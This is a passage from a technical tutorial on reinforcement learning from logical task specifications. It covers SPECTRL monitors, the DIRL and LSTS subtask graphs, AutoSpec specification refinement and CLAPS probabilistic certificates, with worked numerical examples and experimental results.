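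Jothimurugan and colleagues show in their tutorial that, with a finite horizon, a reward of 1 at the end of each successful run meets this requirement. Discounting doesn't change this, because every successful run is rewarded at the same step and so has its reward reduced by the same factor. Learning guarantees for finite-horizon rewards then also apply to specifications.

SPECTRL's monitor can lose some of this faithfulness even with a reward of 1 for success, because the policy has to choose the monitor's transitions before it knows what will happen. With the earlier formula "(A; B) or (A; C)", a policy that has committed to B gets no reward if noise pushes the robot to C's goal, although the run satisfies the formula. For LTL, the tutorial cites Hahn and others (2020) on automata that are "good for MDPs", which let a policy make such choices step by step without lowering its best probability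 of success.

For some tasks with no time limit, no discounted reward is faithful in every environment. One reason is the penalty on delay, which made a sure but slow route lose to a quick gamble in the earlier example. Another is that the probability of eventual success can jump when the environment changes only slightly. Suppose a robot succeeds if a door opens in the room where it is waiting. It can stay in room A or move to room B, from which it cannot return. In one environment, the door in A never opens and the door in B opens with probability x at each step. In the other, the doors are swapped. Moving to B succeeds with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for any x > 0. But a policy's expected discounted reward varies continuously with the transition probabilities, so when x is tiny it differs little between the two rooms.

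Later work gets around the limit by changing an assumption. The tutorial cites a proof by Bozkurt and others (2020) that discounted rewards can capture any LTL formula if the discount factor is suitable, but the suitable factor depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Voloshin and others (2023) instead changed how the discount applies, with a scheme called eventual discounting that preserves the optimal behavior. Alur and others (2023) changed the logic so that formulas give less weight to later events. These formulas translate directly into discounted rewards, but a user who writes one is asking for success to come early.

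## Training a policy on the compiled task

SPECTRL's shaped reward is one number for a whole run, so Jothimurugan and colleagues trained their policies with augmented random search, which needs only that number. In 2021 they instead compiled the same language into a graph of subtasks and trained a policy for each one.

### Random search over whole runs

Augmented random search, which Mania, Guy and Recht published in 2018, treats a policy as a list of numbers θ, the weights of its neural networks. It never examines the individual steps of a run. Each round works like this:

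1. Draw N random directions δ, each a list as long as θ.
2. For each direction, run the policy once with weights θ + νδ and once with θ − νδ, and record the two total rewards, r⁺ and r⁻.
3. Keep the b directions that produced the highest rewards, and update the weights:

```
θ ← θ + α/(b·σ) · sum over the kept directions of (r⁺ − r⁻)·δ
```

Here ν is the size of the trial changes, α is the step size, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards from the kept directions. In the 2021 navigation experiments, N was 30 and b was 15, so each round took 60 runs.

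Because the update divides by σ, multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change the update, but the relative sizes of the rewards still matter. Suppose some of the kept runs stop on the way back to p, with a shaped reward of −36, while others finish with 0.2 or 0.6. The gap of about 36 then dominates σ, and the difference between a narrow and a comfortable success hardly affects the update. The learner starts to improve the margin only when nearly all the runs finish.

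SPECTRL's policy has one network for each monitor state, each with two hidden layers of 30 units. Each network takes the robot's state and the registers as input and outputs the velocity and the transition scores. For the task of going to q and back, the four networks have about 5,000 weights in total. The robot can act differently on its two visits to (5, 0) because a different network controls it each time.

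Random search changes all four networks at once, which makes long tasks harder. Until some run reaches q, the networks for monitor states 2 to 4 have no effect on the reward, so their weights only drift at random. Later, when the search has to improve the network for the return leg, every trial change also disturbs the network for the outward leg. If a run misses q as a result, the learner gets no information about the way back.

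The trained policy takes augmented states as input, but the real environment supplies only the robot's state. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore move the monitor into the policy's memory, which holds the current monitor state and the registers. At each step the controller reads the robot's state, runs the network for the current monitor state, sends the velocity to the robot, and uses the chosen transition to update the memory.

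The robot therefore has to compute the predicates' scores while it works, so it needs the positions of q, p and O. The register for O starts at infinity, which a network cannot use as input, so a programmer has to replace it with a large number.

### Fitting the reward to step-by-step algorithms

Two widely used algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), learn from individual steps. PPO evaluates each action by comparing the rewards that followed it with a learned estimate of the expected rewards. DDPG stores transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and learns from them in random order.

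SPECTRL assigns its shaped reward to a whole run rather than to each transition. If a run ends with the task unfinished, the reward includes a maximum over all the steps since the monitor entered its current state, and the step that attains this maximum is known only when the run ends. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) therefore attaches the whole value to the last transition and gives every other transition a reward of 0. The rewards of a run then add up to its original shaped reward, so SPECTRL's theorem about the order of runs still holds. If all runs have the same length, discounting also preserves the order, because it shrinks every final reward by the same factor.

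This leaves all the feedback at the end. With a discount of 0.99, a final reward 40 steps away is worth about two thirds of its full value at the first step. At 500 steps, the length of Eappen and Jagannathan's larger experiments, it is worth less than 1%.

The reward also depends on the best score since the monitor entered its current state, which the augmented state omits. For example, two robots can both end up waiting at m = (3, 5) in monitor state 1, where one has never been nearer to q and the other came within 2 units of q and drifted back. Their last transitions are identical, but with the constants used earlier their rewards are −95 and −92. A value estimate learned on the augmented state assigns both robots the same value. Adding one register to store the best score would fix this.

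With that register, a designer could also spread the reward over the run, so that the learner gets feedback immediately. The learner's reward at each step would be the change in V, where V is the shaped reward the run would get if it stopped now. A robot that starts at p has V = −100. It receives 6 for coming within 4 units of q, about 30 more when the monitor advances after it reaches q, and so on. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final shaped reward plus 100, so the ranking of runs is unchanged.

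DistSPECTRL, by Eappen and Jagannathan, is designed for teams of agents. If eight agents each have six subtasks to do independently, one monitor for the whole team needs about 1.7 million states, one for each combination of stages. DistSPECTRL instead gives every agent its own copy of the monitor, for a total of 48 states. It distinguishes local predicates, which test one agent, from global predicates, which test the whole team at the same moment. When the agents have to agree, for example before a global subtask or at some branches of an "or", they wait for each other and choose the next transition by majority vote.

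The experiments compared three versions trained with PPO: one with a monitor for each agent, one with the same rewards but the monitor state hidden from the policies, and one with a single central controller.

| Task | Monitor per agent | Monitor state hidden | Central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, two goals together | 99.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| 3 agents, three goals together | 99.1% | 0% | 97.4% |
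| 3 agents, first goal separately, then two together | 97.6% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 8 units in StarCraft 2, retreating and attacking | 86.8% | 0% | 0% |

Hiding the monitor state reduced success to 0% on four of the six tasks in the full comparison, but it did little harm on the third task in the table, which has the same three places as the second. Memory therefore matters, but these figures don't show exactly when.

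With six agents on the third task, both the separate monitors and the central controller dropped to 0%. Eappen and Jagannathan got 94.1% by training small groups first and then merging them. They added a bonus for each merger, large enough that any run at a later stage outranks every run at an earlier one. SPECTRL's shaped reward ranks monitor states the same way.

### The abstract graph

Jothimurugan and colleagues took another approach in 2021 with a method called DIRL, which doesn't use a monitor. It rewrites the formula as an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of states, and each edge stands for the subtask of getting from one region to the next along a safe stretch of states. They build the graph from the formula, one construct at a time:

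- "Achieve b" gives two vertices, a start vertex that covers all states and a final vertex for the states where b holds. One edge joins them, and every stretch counts as safe.
- "φ ensuring b" keeps the graph of φ. It removes from each region the states where b fails, and from each edge the stretches in which b fails at any point.
- "φ₁; φ₂" drops the start vertex of the second graph. It draws edges from every final vertex of the first graph to the vertices that followed the dropped one.
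- "φ₁ or φ₂" merges the two start vertices and keeps the final vertices of both.

The formula "(achieve reach q; achieve reach p) ensuring avoid O" compiles to a chain of three vertices and two edges, both of which require the robot to stay out of O. The task of reaching (10, 10) through either (5, 10) or (10, 0) gives a diamond with four vertices and four edges. In general, the graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path from the start to a final vertex and meets the safety constraints along the way.

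Each edge is now a small task of reaching one place while avoiding others. Its rewards need almost no memory, so step-by-step algorithms fit it directly. At every step the learner gets

```
score of the target predicate  +  min(0, score of the safety predicate)
```

An edge whose constraint changes partway, such as the return leg in "A; (B ensuring b)", needs one extra bit to record whether the earlier constraint has held so far.

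The 2019 paper suggests an "avoid O" score that is never negative, so min(0, score) in the safety term is always 0 and a collision carries no penalty unless the user supplies a score that is negative inside O.

### Choosing a route by success rate

Once DIRL has trained a policy for an edge, it runs the policy many times to estimate the probability P that the policy completes the edge safely. It then gives the edge a weight of −log P. Adding these weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success rates. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, finds such a path by repeatedly processing the nearest unprocessed vertex.

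Suppose that in the diamond the robot can reach (5, 10) with probability 0.95 but get from there to (10, 10) with probability only 0.30. It can reach (10, 0) with probability 0.80 and then (10, 10) with probability 0.90. The search proceeds as follows, with natural logarithms:

| Vertex processed | Cost to reach it | Edges trained next | Cheapest known cost to (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | to (5, 10): 0.95; to (10, 0): 0.80 | none |
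| (5, 10) | 0.05 | to (10, 10): 0.30 | 1.26 |
| (10, 0) | 0.22 | to (10, 10): 0.90 | 0.33 |
| (10, 10) | 0.33 | none, the search ends | 0.33 |

The route through (5, 10) succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the route through (10, 0) with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A learner with a single shaped reward tends to settle on the worse route because its first step is easier, like the warehouse robot at the wrong corner. To switch routes later, the learner has to pass through policies that reach neither (5, 10) nor (10, 0) reliably.

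The search trains an edge only when it processes the vertex where the edge begins, so it sometimes finishes without training every edge. If the leg from (5, 10) had succeeded 90% of the time, the complete route would have had a cost of 0.16, and the search would have ended without training the leg from (10, 0). In the example as given, it had to train all four edges.

DIRL guarantees that the final policy satisfies the specification with at least the probability implied by the path cost, here 0.72. Multiplying the edge probabilities is valid because each edge policy trains from the states where the previous policies leave the robot. The guarantee is a lower bound because a run might also satisfy the formula by accident along another path.

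DIRL is not guaranteed to find the best path. Dijkstra's algorithm is exact when edge weights are fixed, but here the weight of an edge depends on where the robot is when it starts that edge. Suppose one route enters a room with probability 0.9 but on the wrong side, from where the next leg succeeds half the time, for an overall success probability of 0.45. Another enters with probability 0.8 on the right side, from where the next leg succeeds 90% of the time, for 0.72. DIRL keeps the route more likely to reach the room and trains the next leg only from where that route enters, so it ends up with 0.45. For this reason, Jothimurugan and colleagues call the search an effective heuristic.

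### DIRL in the rooms and on the robot arm

The navigation experiments take place in a plane divided into rooms by thick walls with doors. The robot's state is its position, and its action is a speed and a direction. Movement has no noise, so only the starting position is random.

In a version with nine rooms, one specification asks the robot to visit the top-left or the bottom-right corner and then the top-right corner. Walls block the direct way from the bottom right to the top right. A second specification adds an obstacle on the way to the top left, so the more useful first corner is harder to reach, as in the worked example. DIRL learned both tasks. SPECTRL and the other baselines failed on both, except R-AVI, which learned the task without the obstacle.

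The version with 16 rooms tests specifications of increasing length. In each segment, the basic unit, the robot must reach the diagonally opposite room through either of the two remaining corners while avoiding obstacles. The five specifications contain half a segment, one, two, three and four segments, and their graphs have 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. Jothimurugan and colleagues trained each edge policy by augmented random search, with between 6,000 and 72,000 attempts per edge, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. DIRL returns a policy only when its search ends, so each point on its learning curve comes from a separate training run with a different budget.

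None of the baselines got beyond one segment. DIRL reached high success rates on all five specifications, and again when the experimenters closed some of the doors. The number of training steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of final success rates.

Jothimurugan and colleagues give two reasons why SPECTRL stopped working after one segment: it doesn't break the learning problem into simpler ones, and it doesn't plan over the subtasks. The experiments don't separate the two. Length alone cannot be the cause, since SPECTRL had learned to visit five goals in order in the open plane. In the 16-room task with all the doors open, both corners of a segment lead onward, so a wrong turn sets the agent back less than in the nine-room task. This suggests that the failure to decompose the problem was the main problem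 in the 16 rooms, and that the lack of planning mattered more in the nine.

The paper attributes the other baselines' failures to different causes. The TLTL learner has no memory. The two reward-machine algorithms, QRM and HRM, learn by trial and error even at the level of subtasks, where planning would take little computation. R-AVI plans over the same graph, but it trains every edge policy several times from different starting states, whereas DIRL trains each one at most once.

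On the simulated robot arm, DIRL used TD3, a successor of DDPG that learns from single steps. Each edge policy trained for between 1,000 and 4,000 attempts of 40 steps, and the results are averaged over five repetitions. The first two tasks use the four-step block formula from earlier, one with a random goal and the other with a fixed goal. The third is the harder version with the choice of goals and has seven edges. DIRL learned all three, the third somewhat more slowly, and the baselines were ineffective.

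The comparison favours DIRL in two ways. DIRL assumes that training can start from any state the robot has already visited, so it can practise a late subtask directly, while SPECTRL has to complete the earlier ones first. The sample counts also include only the steps spent training edge policies, not the extra runs that estimate success rates. Neither point could plausibly explain why a baseline fails completely, but both make the size of DIRL's advantage uncertain.

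### When to use a monitor and when a graph

A real robot cannot restore an earlier state as a simulator usually can, so Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest running the policies already learned to reach each subtask's starting region. This works but adds training steps. For example, if each earlier leg of a task takes 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, a robot practising the fourth leg reaches its starting region in 73% of attempts and needs up to about 80 steps of travel for every 20 steps of practice. SPECTRL always starts its runs from the beginning, so it doesn't need this procedure.

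DIRL also uses one route for all runs. This can lower the success rate when, for example, a robot is equally likely to start in either half of a wide room with a door at each end. From the left half, it might succeed 90% of the time through the left door and 20% through the right, with the figures reversed from the right half. Any fixed route would then succeed 55% of the time, while a policy that picks the nearer door would succeed 90% of the time. SPECTRL's policy can learn to do this because its choice can depend on the robot's position. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and expect that a modified algorithm could remove it.

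Training each edge alone has a related drawback. The policy for "HoldingObj" gets no reward for a grip that makes lifting easier, since its subtask ends as soon as the predicate holds. If it finishes with a poor grip, the next policy has to start from that grip. SPECTRL's reward covers the whole run, so in principle the early part of the policy learns to make the later part easier.

The monitor has advantages for short tasks with few branches and for tasks where the way one subtask ends affects the next. For long tasks in a simulator, the evidence favours the graph, which also gives a success rate for each subtask, so the user can see where a policy fails.

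### Spending less on hopeless edges

DIRL gives every edge it trains the same training budget, even an edge that cannot be completed. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSTS, a method that aims to reduce this waste. A "teacher" program keeps a running average of the learner's recent reward on each available edge. Most of the time it picks the edge with the highest average, trains the learner on it briefly, and updates the average. When an edge policy passes a set success rate and stops improving, the teacher makes the edges after it available and discards any other edges that only lead to the same place. The learner always starts from the beginning of the task and uses its finished policies to reach the next edge, so LSTS doesn't need to restore earlier states.

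The main test is a grid world where an agent has to pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. One key lies much farther from the door than the other. All methods used PPO, and the results average ten trials:

| Method | Interactions used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.7 million | 96% |
| DIRL, stopping each edge once it has converged | 4.1 million | 95% |
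| DIRL | 5.5 million | 94% |
| QRM | 50 million | 5% |

Shukla and colleagues describe savings of orders of magnitude, which fits the comparison with QRM. The saving against DIRL is a factor of two, and half of that comes from stopping when an edge has converged. A variant of LSTS that continues to the next subtask after completing one, instead of starting over, needed 2.5 million interactions.

LSTS stops exploring other routes to a subgoal, such as a door, once it has one that is good enough, so it may miss the best route. The paper states that the finished chain of policies succeeds with at least the chosen threshold probability, but this holds only if each edge's success rate includes the edges before it. If each edge passes a 95% threshold on its own, a chain of three is guaranteed only about an 86% success rate.

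In a search-and-rescue task, the agent had to open a door, put out a fire and rescue survivors in any order. SPECTRL has no "and" between subtasks, so the graph had 24 separate paths. LSTS succeeded 87% of the time after 8.6 million interactions. None of the four baselines exceeded 5% after 50 million, but DIRL was not among them.

### Policies for specifications they were not trained on

All of these methods train a new policy from scratch for each formula. Kuo and others (2020) and Vaezipoor and others (2021) instead train one policy on many LTL formulas, so that it can follow new formulas built from the same predicates. SpecRLBench tests methods on LTL formulas of this kind. Jothimurugan and others (2021) objected that training one policy on many formulas takes a lot of samples even in fairly simple environments.

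*Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of novelty, in which the formula keeps the same structure but the locations in it change. The example is a two-jointed arm that moves a tower of blocks from one spot to another. The arm takes the top block from the old tower, places it on top of the new one and returns for the next. From one block to the next, the specification changes only in that the old tower is one block shorter and the new tower one block taller.

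Since only the predicates and the starting states change, all the tasks in such a family share one abstract graph. Subramanian and colleagues train a policy for each edge in the first task, along with a rule that converts the policy for any task into the policy for the next. The rule acts on each weight w of the network separately. With a polynomial of degree 2, it is

```
w for the next task  =  κ₂·w²  +  κ₁·w  +  κ₀
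```

where every weight has its own three coefficients. Training chooses the starting weights and the coefficients to maximize the average success probability over the training tasks. To get a policy for the tenth task after the first, the program applies the rule ten times.

The best route may differ between tasks in the same family. In another example, the robot can reach its goal through either of two regions, and its starting position moves to the right from task to task. The best route goes through one region for the first five tasks and through the other for the next five. A smooth rule for the weights cannot produce that switch, so the method also learns a test at each branching vertex that determines which edge each task follows.

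After training on the first four blocks of an eight-block tower, the arm moved the other four without further training. This is encouraging for one family of tasks, but applying the rule repeatedly compounds small errors. If κ₂ and κ₀ are 0 and κ₁ is 1.01 instead of 1, a weight is off by 4% after four tasks, 8% after eight and 49% after forty.

*Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) also addresses shifting task families. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to imitate another policy's recorded actions, which turns part of the problem into ordinary supervised learning.

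## Finding out why training failed and repairing the specification

A shaped reward gives credit for partial progress, so it can rise for a long time while every run still fails. The user has to measure the satisfaction probability separately and, if it is too low, find out whether the learner, the reward or the formula is at fault.

### Measuring satisfaction

To measure how often the trained policy satisfies the formula, the user runs it many times without further learning and checks the formula on each run's list of states. The monitor's final state can miss successes, but a program can check the formula directly by trying every possible cut of the list, which takes very little time on a 40-step run.

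If k of n runs succeed, the estimate is p = k/n and its standard error is

```
sqrt( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

For 970 successes in 1,000 runs, the standard error of the success rate is 0.54 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the result is 97% plus or minus about 1 percentage point.

If no run fails, the formula gives an error of zero, which is too optimistic. A policy with failure rate f completes 1,000 runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^1000, which drops to 5% when f is about 0.3%. So after 1,000 clean runs, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. After n clean runs the bound is about 3/n, so showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 clean runs.

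These intervals cover only one kind of error. Suppose a learner saves 20 policies during training, each with a true success rate of 95%. If the user tests each on 1,000 runs and keeps the best, that policy will typically score about 96.3% by luck, so it needs a second test on fresh runs. The interval also describes only one policy, and training again from a different random start may produce a much worse one. For this reason, a reviewer of the SPECTRL paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues asked for the spread over its five training runs.

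When each edge of the abstract graph has its own policy, multiplying the edges' success rates gives the success rate of the whole chain only if the user tests each edge from the states where the previous policy leaves the robot. Running the whole chain from the beginning avoids this problem.

### From symptom to cause

The most useful record is the monitor state in which each run ended or, with an abstract graph, the success rate of each edge. Together with the reward curve and a few recorded runs, it narrows down the cause of the failure.

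| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Most runs stop in one monitor state | The distance ignores a wall | Train with the length of the shortest open path instead |
| Most runs stop in one monitor state | The previous target contains a trap | Start the next subtask from different parts of that target |
| Reward rises, satisfaction stays at zero | Predicates have mismatched scales | Plot each predicate's score separately |
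| Reward rises, satisfaction stays at zero | Random outcomes make the reward rank policies wrongly | Compare reward and satisfaction across saved policies |
| Satisfaction is high, behavior is wrong | The formula is too weak | Check the formula on a run that the user rejects |

Suppose that 930 of 1,000 runs of the two-goal task end in monitor state 3, in which the robot has reached q and is heading for p. If the robots' final positions cluster against a wall, the straight-line distance is probably the cause. If the robots are still near q, some of them may have entered q's region at a place they can't leave. To test this, the user restores the simulator to the states in which the monitor entered state 3 and trains only the return leg. If there is a trap, the leg will fail from one part of the region and succeed from the rest.

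Many runs getting stuck in state 2 points to a different problem. The policy hasn't learned to choose the transition out of that state, because the monitor can always leave it. Checking the formula directly will then often count successes that the monitor did not record.

A rising reward with no successes is normal early in training and is a sign of trouble only when the reward levels off. Mismatched scales can cause this. Suppose a predicate requires a gripper to be within 0.05 meters of a block and open to within 5 units of 80, on a scale of 0 to 100. If the gripper starts closed and half a meter away, the two scores are −75 and −0.45, and the predicate's score is the minimum, −75. The learner can raise it to −0.45 by opening the gripper without moving the arm. This earns nearly all the available reward while the gripper is still half a meter from the block.

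When outcomes are random, the reward can rank a safe policy that never finishes the task above a risky one that often succeeds, as in the earlier example. If some policy saved during training has a higher satisfaction probability but a lower average reward than the final one, the reward is at fault, and the user can lower the constant C_l. If no saved policy ever succeeded, the user can train with the noise switched off. Success without noise is weaker evidence that the reward is at fault, since removing noise makes almost any task easier. The user can also count the finished runs with a reward of exactly 0, in which the robot hit the obstacle.

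When satisfaction is high but the robot behaves badly, the user should check the formula on one of the bad runs. If the formula is true on that run, as it would be for the arm that throws its block past the goal, more training won't help. If it is false, the program that counts successes has a bug.

### How AutoSpec refines a specification

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, December 2025, revised February 2026) introduces AutoSpec, a tool that automates part of this work. AutoSpec works on the abstract graph and wraps around a learner that trains one policy per edge, such as DIRL or LSTS. For each edge whose policy falls short of a success-rate threshold set by the user, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries four changes in a fixed order. It keeps the first change that lifts the retrained edge above the threshold, and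 the learner then trains again on the new graph.

For an edge from region u to region u′, the four changes are:

- SeqRefine shrinks regions, in two parts. ReachRefine keeps only the part of u′ inside the convex hull of the target states that the runs reached. (The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex region that contains them, like a rubber band stretched around pins.) AvoidRefine takes the last few states of each run that ended somewhere unsafe and removes their convex hull from the safe region.
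- AddRefine collects the middle state of each successful run and makes the convex hull of these states a waypoint, so that one long edge becomes two short ones.
- PastRefine looks at where the runs started. It finds a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, that separates the starts that led to success from the others, and keeps only the good side of u as the starting region.
- OrRefine looks for other regions that already have an edge to u′ and adds an edge from u to each of them, so that the robot can take a detour.

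ReachRefine removes parts of a target that no run reaches, so it can't remove a trap that the robot enters. PastRefine removes such traps when AutoSpec moves on to the next edge. Suppose q's region runs from x = 4 to x = 6 and has a pit between 4 and 4.5. If the robot is equally likely to arrive anywhere in the region, a quarter of runs fall into the pit. If the return leg succeeds 96% of the time from everywhere else, its overall success rate is 72%. PastRefine removes the part of the region below x = 4.5, which raises the return leg's success rate to 96%. The outward leg now has to hit a narrower target. If it does so 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds in about 91% of runs.

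The published algorithm evaluates a change by the retrained edge alone, which can be misleading. If the only good starting states formed a thin sliver of q's region, the return leg would perform very well from them, but the outward leg would almost never reach them. PastRefine also cannot help on the first edge, because the environment decides where the robot starts.

### What the guarantee covers

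Every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This holds for SeqRefine and PastRefine because they only make regions smaller. With AddRefine, a run that visits the waypoint still travels from u to u′ inside the same safe region. With OrRefine, both legs of the detour must stay within the safe region of the original edge, so a run that takes the detour also completes that edge. A refinement based on bad sampled runs may be useless, but it is still sound.

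Any fixed policy is therefore at most as likely to satisfy the refined specification as the original. Refinement can help only by making a good policy easier to learn. It may also rule out the best policy, for example if AvoidRefine closes a narrow door that a better-trained robot could have used.

AutoSpec can miss a refinement that would work, and Ambadkar and his coauthors argue that every sound method must have this weakness. Their argument applies even to the simplest kind of task, reaching a region with at least a given probability. A coordinate with unlimited digits can store a computer's memory, and the environment's transition rule can run one step of a program. Reaching the region can then mean that the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A method that always found a workable refinement, or correctly reported that none existed, would have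 to decide this.

The argument applies only to runs of unlimited length, not to SPECTRL's 40-step runs. For these, the obstacle is practical, because there are far too many possible regions to try and each trial requires training a policy that may fail for unrelated reasons.

### Results with DIRL and LSTS

Each targeted test uses a plane with nine rooms and contains one deliberate fault. The figures are averages over five DIRL training runs, with policies trained by PPO.

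| Fault | Refinement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | ReachRefine | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest way leads through a dangerous passage | AvoidRefine | 30% | 75% |
| One policy has to cover a long route | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting states lead nowhere | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, the way from one intermediate region to the goal was blocked, so the robot never reached the goal from there. OrRefine added an edge to a second intermediate region, from which the robot could reach the goal.

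The gains are large, but each test has a fault that matches one of the four repairs, so the tests don't show how often real specifications fail in these ways. Ambadkar and his coauthors also set the threshold at 99%, so the algorithm as printed would reject a change that reaches only 85%. Either the experiments used a looser rule, or the curves include changes that the printed algorithm would have discarded.

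A harder test has 100 rooms and randomly placed regions, and each pair of neighboring rooms has a door with probability one half. The robot has to pass through one of two regions, then a central one, then one of two more, then reach the goal. With DIRL alone, the success rate levelled off at about 20%. With AutoSpec it reached about 60% according to the main text and about 50% according to the appendix. The figures for individual edges also differ. In the main text, critical edges rise from below 20% to above 90%, while the appendix gives 50–70% for the most common bottleneck, the way out of the central region. The test used only five random layouts, so a single layout could move the average by up to 20 points.

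AutoSpec took 390 seconds on average, compared with 240 for DIRL, because it trained four to seven extra edges. The paper does not report how DIRL performs with the extra time, but DIRL had stopped improving, so more time might not have helped much.

AutoSpec failed when paired with LSTS on a 100-room task, where success stayed at 0% on the edges to the last two intermediate regions and the goal. ReachRefine needs states that the robot reached in the target, and AddRefine and PastRefine need successful runs, so none of the three had the data it needed. Ambadkar and his coauthors attribute the failure to LSTS spreading its training over many edges instead of practising one until it works. AutoSpec is therefore most useful on an edge that succeeds some of the time. On an edge that never succeeds, the user first has to get a few successes some other way, for example by adding a waypoint by hand.

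### Faults that refinement cannot reach

AutoSpec assumes the original formula is correct, so it won't detect a formula that is too weak or repair one that excludes what the user wants. Suppose the user types (5, 1) instead of (5, 10) for q. A robot that flies to (5, 10) and back without passing near (5, 1) fails the formula and every refinement of it, because refinements never accept a run that the original rejects. Only the user can fix this, by editing the formula.

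Refinement can move the task further from what the user intended. If a robot should inspect a whole storeroom but the formula only requires it to enter, ReachRefine may shrink the storeroom to the strip just inside the door. This refinement is logically sound but useless for inspection. The user should look at the refined regions before accepting them, which is easy when they can be drawn on a map but hard when they are convex hulls in a robot arm's high-dimensional state space.

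### Proving a success rate

Sampling covers only the starting states and run lengths that the user tried. If runs have no time limit, a finite run can't prove that a robot failed to arrive, because it may still arrive later. CLAPS, which Žikelić and others presented in 2023 in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, proves a lower bound on the probability of satisfying a SPECTRL formula. The bound holds from every permitted starting state and for runs of any length.

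The proof for each edge rests on a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

```
V ≥ 0   everywhere
V ≤ 1   in the starting region
V ≥ λ   in the unsafe region, for some λ > 1
V falls on average by at least some ε > 0 per step,
        in every state outside the target where V < λ
```

If a quantity never goes below zero and falls on average, the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to λ is at most 1/λ. It also can't keep falling forever, so the robot eventually reaches the target unless the quantity climbs to λ first. The robot therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

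A robot starts at position 1 in a corridor with positions 0 to 3. The target is at 0, and there is a pit at 3. Each step moves the robot one position towards the target with probability 3/4 and one position towards the pit with probability 1/4. The certificate V(x) = x falls by half a unit per step on average and equals 3 at the pit, which guarantees a success rate of at least 67%. The certificate V(x) = 2^x − 1 also falls on average and equals 7 at the pit, which raises the guarantee to 86%. The true rate is 12/13, or about 92%. A low bound may therefore be due to a poor choice of certificate, even when the policy is good.

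CLAPS trains two neural networks for each edge, one for the policy and one for V. A verifier divides the state space into small cells and checks slightly stricter conditions in each, using a limit on how fast the networks can change. It passes any violations back to the learner as training examples, and the loop repeats until the check succeeds or time runs out. CLAPS also has a sharper bound, which uses a lower limit on the number of steps the robot needs to reach danger. With the values given for its test environment, this bound raises the proven probability of success at λ = 100 from 99% to 99.87%.

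CLAPS processes the regions of the abstract graph in order, from start to goal. At each region it searches for the highest success rate it can prove for every useful incoming edge, and it keeps the route whose rates have the highest product. Multiplying the rates is valid because each certificate holds from every state in the edge's starting region, however the robot arrived there. In DIRL, how the robot arrived can make the search choose the wrong route.

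In the experiment, a robot with noisy movement had to cross nine rooms without touching the walls. A single policy trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and CLAPS could prove nothing about it. CLAPS then proved lower bounds on the probability of success for nine separate edges, ranging from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route used three of these edges, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a bound of 33.0% for the whole task. The plotted runs of this combined policy never touched a wall, so its real success rate is probably far higher. Each edge had a time limit of four hours. The method also needs the environment's exact equations of motion and noise distribution, while SPECTRL and DIRL need only a simulator to sample from.

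Higher bounds are possible on single tasks. Proving a 99.9999% bound requires V to rise from 1 to a million between the starting region and the unsafe one, and a function that steep needs an extremely fine grid of cells. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter limits on how fast the networks vary, they consistently verified reach-and-avoid tasks at 99.9999%.

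In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) used the nine-room environment to study what old certificates still prove after an unknown change in one room, such as a water spill. If m is the lowest value of the certificate function V in that room, the robot enters it with probability at most 1/m. The certificate therefore still proves the smaller of its old bound and 1 − 1/m. In one example, the bound for one edge dropped from 88% to 70%. Computing new certificates from scratch took about 919 seconds per task on data-center GPUs, and reusing the old ones cut the computation by three orders of magnitude. The average bound for the whole trip was 38% with reuse and 20% from scratch. It reached 42% when the verifier started from the old certificates and refined them.

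Newer work extends certificates in other ways. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns a class of properties that includes endless tasks such as patrolling, which SPECTRL can't express. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) removes the need to know the environment's probabilities, but it covers only reaching a goal and leaves tasks that also involve avoiding something to future work.

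## How the derived rewards compare with hand-designed ones

A satisfaction probability measures how good a policy is, but not whether the user gained anything by writing a formula instead of a reward. Testing that requires training policies both ways on the same task. Several teams have done this, but Jothimurugan and colleagues did not in the experiments that introduced SPECTRL.

### What a fair comparison needs

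A difference between two trained policies is evidence about their rewards only if little else differs. Four conditions matter most:

- **Same learner.** Both rewards go to the same learning algorithm, with the same number of attempts. PPO and similar algorithms learn from the reward at each step, so a reward that arrives only at the end of a run starts at a disadvantage.
- **Same memory.** A hand-designed reward could lose only because its policy has no memory, as some of Eappen and Jagannathan's policies failed once they could not see the monitor state.
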